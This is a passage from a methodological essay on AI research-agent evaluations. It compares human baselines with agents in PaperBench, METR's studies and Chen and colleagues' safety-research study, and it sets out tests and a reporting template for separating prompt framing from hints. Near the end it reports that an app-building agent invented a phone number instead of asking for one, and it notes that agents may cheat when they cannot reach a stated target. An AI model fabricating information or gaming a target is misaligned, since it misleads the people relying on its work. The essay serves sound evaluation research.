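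Selection also raises the human score. After the first week, the researchers graded all three attempts at each paper and extended only the best one, while o1's score appears to be an average of three runs. In the published results for o1's 12-hour runs, its average score over all 20 papers is 24.4%, but taking the best of its three attempts at each paper gives 29.8%. If o1 gained as much on the three papers in the human comparison, selection would account for about a third of the 14.8-point gap, and people would still be clearly ahead.

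Participants may also have learned something from the selection after a week. Anyone who knew the selection rule and was asked to continue would learn that their attempt was the best so far, whereas o1 never received a grade during its run.

The best human attempts earned 72.4% of the credit for writing the code but only 8.9% of the credit for matching the papers' results. These scores are what a few well-chosen people achieved in 48 hours, so they don't establish the limit of human ability.

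### What a maintainer knows

Prior information can save a lot of time. In a METR study by Kwa and colleagues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own code as the people who maintained it.

Agents did worse on these issues than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would predict. This makes sense because an agent, like a contractor, is usually seeing the codebase for the first time.

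*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) studied developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average and had each made about 1,500 changes. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. An evaluator could give an agent all the code and documentation and still leave out most of what the developers had learned in those five years.

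The choice of human baseline can greatly change a claim about agents. Kwa and colleagues measure an agent by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, based on the times of skilled people without prior knowledge of the task. If people with that knowledge worked 5 to 18 times faster, the horizon based on their times would be about 22 to 6 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months, so the difference amounts to roughly 16 to 29 months of progress.

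That calculation is only an illustration, because the factor comes from a small set of issues in one organization's code. Contractors may also have differed from maintainers in skill. The factor would probably be smaller for self-contained tasks such as RE-Bench's, which come with most of the information a newcomer needs.

Both baselines are valid. A contractor is the better comparison for measuring an agent's skill, because the two start with similar information. If a company is deciding whether an agent could take over a maintainer's work, the maintainer is the better comparison, since the company would lose the maintainer's knowledge.

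### Twenty-eight researchers and a team of agents

Chen and colleagues compared Claude agents with 28 AI safety researchers but gave the two groups very different information. The agents' win on all seven faults is therefore easy to misread.

The researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and received $150 an hour. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up their proposals, but the concept had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored the proposals.

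Besides their literature review, the agents received a briefing with the model's current score on each benchmark and a one-line hint about how to improve it. For one test of hallucination, the hint was to answer using only what the passage states. After each attempt, the agents saw its score on every benchmark and learned whether it had damaged the model's general abilities. The five agents in a team also shared their results and code, and could work for up to 48 hours.

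The scoring made feedback especially valuable. The score is the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, so it is zero if a method closes none of the gap on any one of them. A method that closes 60% of the gap on one benchmark, 50% on another and none on a third scores 0, but closing 5% on the third would raise the score to about 25%. An agent could see which benchmark was lowering its score and work on that, while a researcher had to do well on all of them without seeing any results.

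In the best human proposal on deception, the writer tried to cope with this by including instructions for what to do if the training turned out too weak or harmed the model's other abilities, results the writer would never see. The proposal and the agents' best method share a central idea, which is to train the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question. The agents' method closed 82% of the gap. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, this is 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at about 68%. Since the central idea is the same, refinement probably explains most of the difference, at least for this fault.

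Anthropic's summary also compares 85% for the agents with 20% for the researchers on deception. The 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, one per run, while the 20% is the average of six single proposals. Both figures are correct, but a reader could easily take them for a measure of skill, even though only the agents' figure comes after a long search.

Chen and colleagues and Anthropic are right not to treat the result as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not iterate. Chen and colleagues also rightly note that picking the highest of 150 noisy scores overstates the agents' performance. They interpret the study as support for a division of labor in which agents find promising methods and people refine them, but the study didn't test whether people would refine the methods well.

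On the four faults where a valid human proposal scored above zero, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best one, so their early attempts were no better than that proposal. This suggests that the agents' advantage came more from repeated attempts than from better first ideas. It doesn't show that a typical researcher's first idea beats a typical agent's, because the agents were compared with the best of several people.

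The agents' advantage is larger in cost than in time. Across all seven faults, the team took an average of 6.4 hours to pass the best human idea (95% CI 1.9 to 10.9). For five agents at about $4 an hour each, that is $128 in model costs, compared with up to $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time. The $128 excludes the cost of the GPUs the agents used.

### Comparing the two sides item by item

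An evaluator can check information parity before the study begins by listing what each side will have:

| Item | How the two sides can differ | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Task text | PaperBench gave people help with setup and gave agents warnings about their tools | Keep a shared core and publish each side's additions |
| Method hints | Chen and colleagues gave agents recipes for known methods | Give people the same recipes |
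| Time display | People notice time passing, but an agent may not check a clock | State the same limit to both and show both the time left |
| Feedback | Agents saw a score after each attempt, but the 28 researchers saw none | Allow both sides the same number of scored attempts |
| Tools | PaperBench's participants could use AI assistants | Provide the same computer and report what help people used |
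| Chance to ask | A person may be able to write to the organizers | Give the answers to both sides in writing |
| Motivation | Hourly pay rewards time spent, while a prompt may ask for the best possible score | Pay people partly by score, and ask both sides for their best work |

PaperBench gave both human experts and agents clarifications from the papers' original authors, which answer many questions in advance. Evaluators could add to such clarifications by letting people ask questions in a pilot study and recording the answers.

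Background knowledge is harder to equalize. Evaluators can't remove a person's experience or an agent's memory, but they can at least measure it. They can ask people whether they have worked on the problem before, and they can ask the model to describe the published solution without looking it up, much as METR did with the speedrun records. Tasks based on unpublished work, such as the ones Kirgis and colleagues used, avoid most of the memory problem.

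*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, has a checklist that would also suit evaluations of research agents. Under this checklist, evaluators should report the number of human participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also describe the testing conditions, including what resources people could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI evaluation. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of reference.

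A report on research agents should also include the full instructions given to the human experts and to the agents. If it says only that the instructions were "similar", readers can't judge whether an extra paragraph gave one side an advantage.

### When the two sides should have different instructions

Holding human experts and agents to identical conditions can make it harder to measure how well each can do. An agent may work best with a prompt that tells it to take one step at a time, which would only slow a person down. A person may need a familiar code editor and a night's sleep. Making both work under the same conditions would lower at least one score, and the results might reflect the conditions more than either's ability.

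PaperBench is partly a comparison of human experts and AI agents. Starace and colleagues adjusted the agents' prompts after trial runs, while the experts chose their own tools and worked on papers that suited them. These differences are reasonable because they helped each side use its own abilities.

When an evaluation compares the best performances of human experts and agents, it is hard to tell whether the evaluator put equal effort into both. A team may spend months improving an agent's scaffold and then hire experts for a day, or pick excellent experts and test them against an agent with a hastily written prompt. Either result would partly reflect the evaluator's effort. Such a comparison therefore needs a budget for each side and a record of what the evaluator tried while preparing both.

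By this standard, Chen and colleagues gave the agents conditions close to their best, but did not do the same for the researchers. They acknowledge that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas with more incentives, resources and time. Paying for 30 proposals at up to eight hours each could have cost $36,000. At the same hourly rate, paying one researcher per fault to work for 48 hours and revise a method after seeing its scores would have cost about $50,000, plus computing costs.

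## Where framing ends and solving part of the task begins

An evaluator who wants to measure an agent's best performance still has to decide how much to put in the prompt. Telling the agent it has eight hours only frames the task, while telling it which optimizer and learning rate to use solves part of it. Many real instructions fall between these two, and where to draw the line depends on how the score will be used.

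### Five tests for a sentence in the prompt

The quickest test for a task hint, though a rough one, is whether the sentence would still make sense in the prompt for another task. The result depends on which other task the evaluator has in mind. "Lower the learning rate if training becomes unstable" suits almost any project that trains a neural network but is useless for designing an aircraft. The test also applies only to what the evaluator adds after telling the agent what to produce, which tools it has and how the work will be graded, because the task description is always specific to its task.

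Advice that would suit many tasks can still give away the answer to one of them. Suppose an evaluator adds "check whether a recent library release could speed up any part of this" to the prompt for the speedrun task that FlexAttention solves, because the answer is a recent library release. General advice is safer if the evaluator chooses it before looking at the solutions and puts it in every prompt.

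Another test is whether someone could write the sentence without knowing the solution. An evaluator can apply this test by having a person who hasn't seen the solution write the instructions. But that person's suggestions can still make choices for the agent, as the experts' ideas did in Chen and colleagues' study. A number in the prompt can also give away information about the solution. Kirgis and colleagues based their computing budgets on the original authors' estimates of what each question would need. An agent that sees a GPU budget of $100 can infer that a good answer doesn't require very large experiments.

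An evaluator can also use the logs to measure whether the sentence narrows the set of approaches the agent considers. Suppose 10 of 40 runs work on the training data without the sentence, and 30 of 40 do with it. The sentence has raised the chance of that choice from 25% to 75%, a gain of log₂(0.75/0.25), or about 1.6 bits. An outright order to work on the data would add 2 bits if every run followed it, so the softer sentence has most of the effect of an order.

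Rules, like hints, narrow the agent's choice of approaches. A ban on training on the test questions removes the easiest way to get a high score, and a four-hour limit removes long training jobs. Because these rules define the task, the evaluator should count as help only sentences that steer the agent toward better approaches among the permitted ones.

One way to tell framing from solving part of the task is to ask whether a user in real deployment would supply the sentence. An engineer handing a training project to an agent would probably mention the deadline and what colleagues had already tried, but not the best learning rate, because anyone who knew it would set it themselves. This test keeps an evaluation realistic, but users differ in how much they know, so evaluators have to specify which kind of user they have in mind.

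The final question is whether the sentence replaces a skill that the evaluation claims to measure. "Do not submit early" is harmless in a test of engineering skill, but in a test of unattended research it does part of the task for the agent, because deciding when to stop is one of the skills being measured. This question should settle most disputes, since it is the only one that depends on what people will conclude from the score. The others mainly help an evaluator notice a sentence that needs a closer look.

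Evaluators can separate framing from solving only if they say precisely what the evaluation measures. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) makes this the first of six recommendations for long tests in real settings. Evaluators should do this before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to decide that choosing a method was never part of the test. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for registering evaluations in advance, which would help.

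### The Princeton team's rule

Kirgis and colleagues used a version of the test of whether guidance would also apply to other tasks. They gave the agents no guidance specific to either research question and changed the scaffold only in ways that would suit machine learning research in general. The papers' original authors wrote the questions "without hinting at promising paths".

The exploration gate and the reviewing subagent satisfy this rule because both would make sense in almost any machine learning project. Telling the alarm agent which kind of signal to try next would have broken the rule.

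The questions themselves are harder to judge. The background for the accuracy alarm question listed four useful features of the models that the alarm had to monitor, including that they take labeled examples as part of their input and that users can calculate how the output responds to small internal changes. It described an alarm that doesn't use these features as "leaving signal on the table". The question also required the agent to explain why its approach depended on this type of model.

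This advice fits no other task, and it pushes the agent toward one group of approaches. It may not even have been good. The agent tested several internal signals of this kind, and they failed. The original author who reviewed the paper said that, in their experience, such signals don't work. The only result the reviewer considered respectable came from a method that used the model's predictions and ignored its internals.

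The background may therefore have slowed the agent down, although nobody ran the project without it. The team's description is still defensible, because the question left the choice of method open and didn't reveal a solution. But an expert's background notes can contain opinions about where to look, and a reader needs the full text to notice them.

The personality question required methods that change the model's weights, not its activations (the internal signals it produces as it runs). This requirement is better treated as part of the task than as an approach suggestion, though it resembles one, because the aim was to learn what weight changes could do, and an agent that used another method would have answered a different question. Even so, the agent did not have to make that choice itself.

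The rule also doesn't cover when the evaluator chooses the guidance. After pilot runs on the same two questions, the team added several lines to the prompt to address recurring failures, such as too little exploration. Each line may suit any project, but the team chose it in response to failures on these two questions. An evaluator could avoid this by running the pilots on other questions, although each question would require another unpublished paper and a willing author.

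### Which failures METR lets an evaluator fix

METR (2024), in its guidelines for elicitation, starts from the agent's failures instead of from the sentences in the prompt. The evaluator first improves the agent on a set of development tasks, then runs it on separate test tasks and sorts the remaining failures into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Examples | What the evaluator may do on the test tasks |
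|---|---|---|
| Spurious, with an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks | Submitting an unchecked answer with budget left; not knowing how the tools work | Fix it and rerun, correct it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Tradeoff, where a fix for one task may hurt on another | Dropping an approach too easily; pursuing a poor one for too long | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development tasks and leave what remains |
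| Real, with no obvious fix | Lacking expertise in the subject; forgetting the goal | Leave it |

For missing information, METR draws the line much as Kirgis and colleagues do. A failure is spurious if adding the same text to every prompt would solve the problem. If the agent lacks a fact or hint specific to one task, the failure is real, and the evaluator should leave it uncorrected. One exception follows from information parity. If human experts implicitly used information that the agent couldn't get, METR counts this as a fault in the task, and the evaluator may correct it.

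METR also expects that an attentive person without expertise in the subject could spot and correct a spurious lapse in behavior. Such a person could remind the agent to check its answer, but it would usually take an expert to tell the agent that its dataset is too artificial to support a conclusion.

The two approaches differ most on help during a run. METR lets the evaluator treat a tradeoff as spurious, and it lists giving up on an approach too easily as a tradeoff. An evaluator could therefore tell the alarm agent that it had dropped an idea too soon and let it continue. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, this would have supplied the judgment they wanted to test. METR's permission better suits its own purpose of estimating what a model could do after a plausible amount of further training or better prompting.

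Counting a failed run as a success is the most questionable of METR's options. An agent that submits early might have failed anyway, and Kirgis and colleagues think their agents would have. Correcting the problem and letting the run continue takes more work but produces evidence of whether the agent would have succeeded. METR warns in its guide to autonomy evaluations that correcting failures by hand can take a lot of labor.

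METR describes the guidelines as reasoned guesses that it hadn't yet tried in a full evaluation, and people can reasonably disagree about the categories. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent asked for help when it couldn't find login details it had already received. They call this a memory-management issue rather than a gap in capability, but still count it as the agent's failure. METR lists trouble using information from earlier in the context as a real failure.

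### Practice at other institutions

Government bodies mostly address how hard an evaluator should try to get a model's best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers repairing "egregious failures", trying every prompting technique that might help and preventing test material from leaking into development. Its examples include prompts that encourage an agent to think strategically or divide a task into parts. Both are general advice, though dividing a task may be one of the skills being tested.

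Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI models must match their elicitation to the abilities of likely misusers and to the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares the practices of eight developers with the code. This requirement permits prompt engineering but does not specify how much a misuser would know about a particular task.

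In January 2026, NIST announced a draft of voluntary practices for benchmark evaluations, including those of agents, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to the announcement, consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, left agent evaluations out of its best-practice document. For questions such as scaffold design, it refers readers to the NIST draft and the example protocol of METR (2024), among other sources. METR's elicitation guidelines are probably still the clearest public statement of which hints an evaluator may give.

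Laboratories differ on where framing ends. The warnings that OpenAI's team added to PaperBench would apply to any of its 20 papers. Anthropic's researchers gave their agents a one-line hint about how to improve on each benchmark, and METR's rule would exclude such hints. Giving them was reasonable for finding methods that reduce a model's faults, but it makes the results less useful for judging what the agents could do unaided.

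### Eleven sentences, from framing to solution

The table applies two of the five tests to invented sentences for a project that trains a language model. The classification is based on all five.

| Sentence | Suits other kinds of task? | Possible without knowing the solution? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You have eight hours." | Yes | Yes | Framing |
| "The file reader shows one page at a time." | Yes, with the same tools | Yes | Framing |
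| "Do not train on the test questions." | Wherever there is a hidden test | Yes | Framing |
| "Keep working until the time is up." | Yes | Yes | Framing, unless the evaluation measures when agents stop |
| "Check how much scores vary before you trust a gain." | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| "We tried a larger batch size, and it didn't help." | No | Yes | Disputed |
| "A score of 0.8 is achievable." | No | Usually not | Disputed |
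| "Most gains come from the data." | No | Sometimes | Disputed |
| "Attention takes up most of the running time." | No | Yes, by timing the script | Part of the solution |
| "Use the Muon optimizer." | No | Only as a guess | Part of the solution |
| "Use Muon with a learning rate of 0.02." | No | Only as a guess | A larger part of the solution |

The advice about varying scores is general, but it can hide a difference in skill. Only some of the agents in Prime Intellect's August experiment measured the variation unprompted. If the evaluator tells every agent to measure it, the score no longer shows which ones would have thought to do so. This matters much more in a test of research judgment than in a test of coding.

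Telling the agent about a failed attempt, such as the one about batch size (the number of examples the model processes at each training step), helps a little by ruling something out. For agent A in the earlier worked example, ruling out one of the four poor approaches raises the chance of success from 16% to (0.6 + 3 × 0.05) / 4, or 19%, far below the 60% with a perfect hint. A colleague would normally mention failed attempts, so including them seems fair in a test of how useful the agent is, as long as the evaluation report lists them.

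"A score of 0.8 is achievable" doesn't name a method, yet it can greatly change how long an agent should keep looking. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a score of 0.8 is possible. If it is possible, each independent attempt has a 20% chance of reaching it. After five failures, the agent should lower its estimate to

0.5 × 0.8⁵ / (0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5) ≈ 0.25

The next attempt then has only about a 5% chance of success, and stopping may be sensible. An agent that knows the score is achievable still has a 20% chance, which is a good reason to continue. The sentence removes the need to judge whether the score is achievable, which researchers on an open problem have to do for themselves.

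Telling the alarm agent that a working alarm existed would have ruled out the agent's main conclusion. But in a replication, the published result already shows what is achievable, and withholding it would make the task less realistic. A target such as 0.8 can also do harm, because an agent may stop once it reaches the target, or cheat if it can't.

"Most gains come from the data" leaves a lot to the agent, which still has to find a good dataset, filter it and train on it. But it can change how the agent divides its attempts. Imagine an agent with 20 independent attempts, which it would otherwise spread evenly over data, optimizer, architecture and training schedule. If an attempt on the data works 10% of the time and any other attempt 2%, the chance of at least one success is

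- without the sentence, 1 − 0.9⁵ × 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 56%;
- with all 20 attempts on the data, 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

An agent that already knew this would gain nothing. Whether the sentence is a hint also depends on its source. An evaluator might include it in every prompt of a benchmark about training small models because it is common knowledge in the field, but it is a hint if the evaluator took it from an analysis of the winning entries. Either way, it doesn't belong in a benchmark such as PostTrainBench, which leaves the strategy to the agent.

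Messages during a run raise the same problem. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) separates cues, which draw the agent's attention to information it already has, from more direct help that gives it a concrete direction. "Your last three runs ended with the same error" is a cue, and "reduce the batch size" is a direction. The agent still carries out the task in both cases, but noticing a repeated error is also a research skill, so even a cue can solve part of the task. The paper cautions that a generic reminder may be uninformative and that a misguided cue may interrupt a reasonable plan.

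### Why the line moves with the purpose

A safety evaluator who wants to know the most a model could do may accept help that a forecaster of unaided research must exclude. The evaluator doesn't want to miss a dangerous ability, and someone misusing the model can rewrite the prompt as often as they like. The forecaster must exclude that help because the goal is to find out what happens when nobody is there to write a better prompt.

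The main objection to generous prompts is that they make agents look more autonomous than they are. If an evaluator supplies the method, tells the agent to keep working and restarts it when it gets stuck, a high score no longer means that the agent did the research. Kapoor and colleagues accept that undocumented interventions can have this effect. Their app agent needed five interventions, four because of Apple's requirements or a software crash and one because of the missing login details. Because they describe all five, readers can disagree with how they classified the crash, which they admit was a judgment call.

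The counterargument is that a bare prompt understates what a motivated user could obtain. AI Security Institute researchers cite evidence that elicitation can improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. That figure covers tools and scaffolds as well as prompts, so it doesn't measure what hints alone add. Still, it is a strong reason not to be reassured by a low score from a minimal setup.

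This reply justifies only the help that a real user could give. The institute's researchers note that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A novice could tell an agent to keep going and check its work, and a well-funded group of specialists could also suggest methods. Neither could copy a solution that only the evaluator has seen. A safety evaluation should therefore usually exclude hints taken from the answer, unless the evaluator wants to know how close the agent is to succeeding alone. METR likewise tries to keep its protocol from being overly conservative, so it doesn't treat every conceivable kind of help as realistic.

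For automated AI research, the relevant user may be the laboratory itself. In that case, a prompt that gives a lot of help is realistic for estimating how much agents speed up the researchers' work, but not for forecasting whether agents could continue that work without them.

Framing that contains no hints can still change what an agent does. To make sure their app agent would ask for help when appropriate, Kapoor and colleagues told it that they would judge it on avoidable requests for human input, but that it could freely pass on obstacles such as CAPTCHAs (tests that tell people from programs). Later, when Apple's form required a phone number, the agent invented one instead of asking. They suspect that the framing encouraged this.

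### A reporting template

Readers can decide for themselves where framing ends and solving begins only if they can see what the agent received. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) is a good model for reporting the prompt. It reproduces the system prompts from the run records and states that the tested agent received no hints about exploration or efficiency. Copying the text from the records also avoids printing an earlier draft by mistake.

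*Memphis* sets a good example by reporting scores both with and without its hint. Readers can use the lower score to judge the agent's unaided ability and the higher one to judge its potential with guidance.

The template below has invented entries for a speedrun evaluation:

| Item | What to report | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The ability that the score is supposed to measure | Finding and implementing a speedup unaided |
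| Full prompt text | System prompt, task and every automatic message, copied from the run records | Appendix with all messages |
| Hints and their authors | Each task-specific sentence, who wrote it, and whether they had seen a solution or earlier runs | "Use Muon", in half the runs; written by an evaluator who had seen the next record |
| Time limits | Stated limit, enforced limit and any time signals | Eight hours stated and enforced; timer available |
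| Continuation rule | What the scaffold does when the agent stops | Sends "Please continue" until the enforced limit |
| Human interventions | When, why and how a person stepped in, and whether the agent could have avoided it | Hour 3: restarted a crashed server; unavoidable |
| Scores with and without help | Means, number of runs and intervals for both | 0.15 without the hint (0.05 to 0.25) and 0.42 with it (0.30 to 0.54); 12 runs each |
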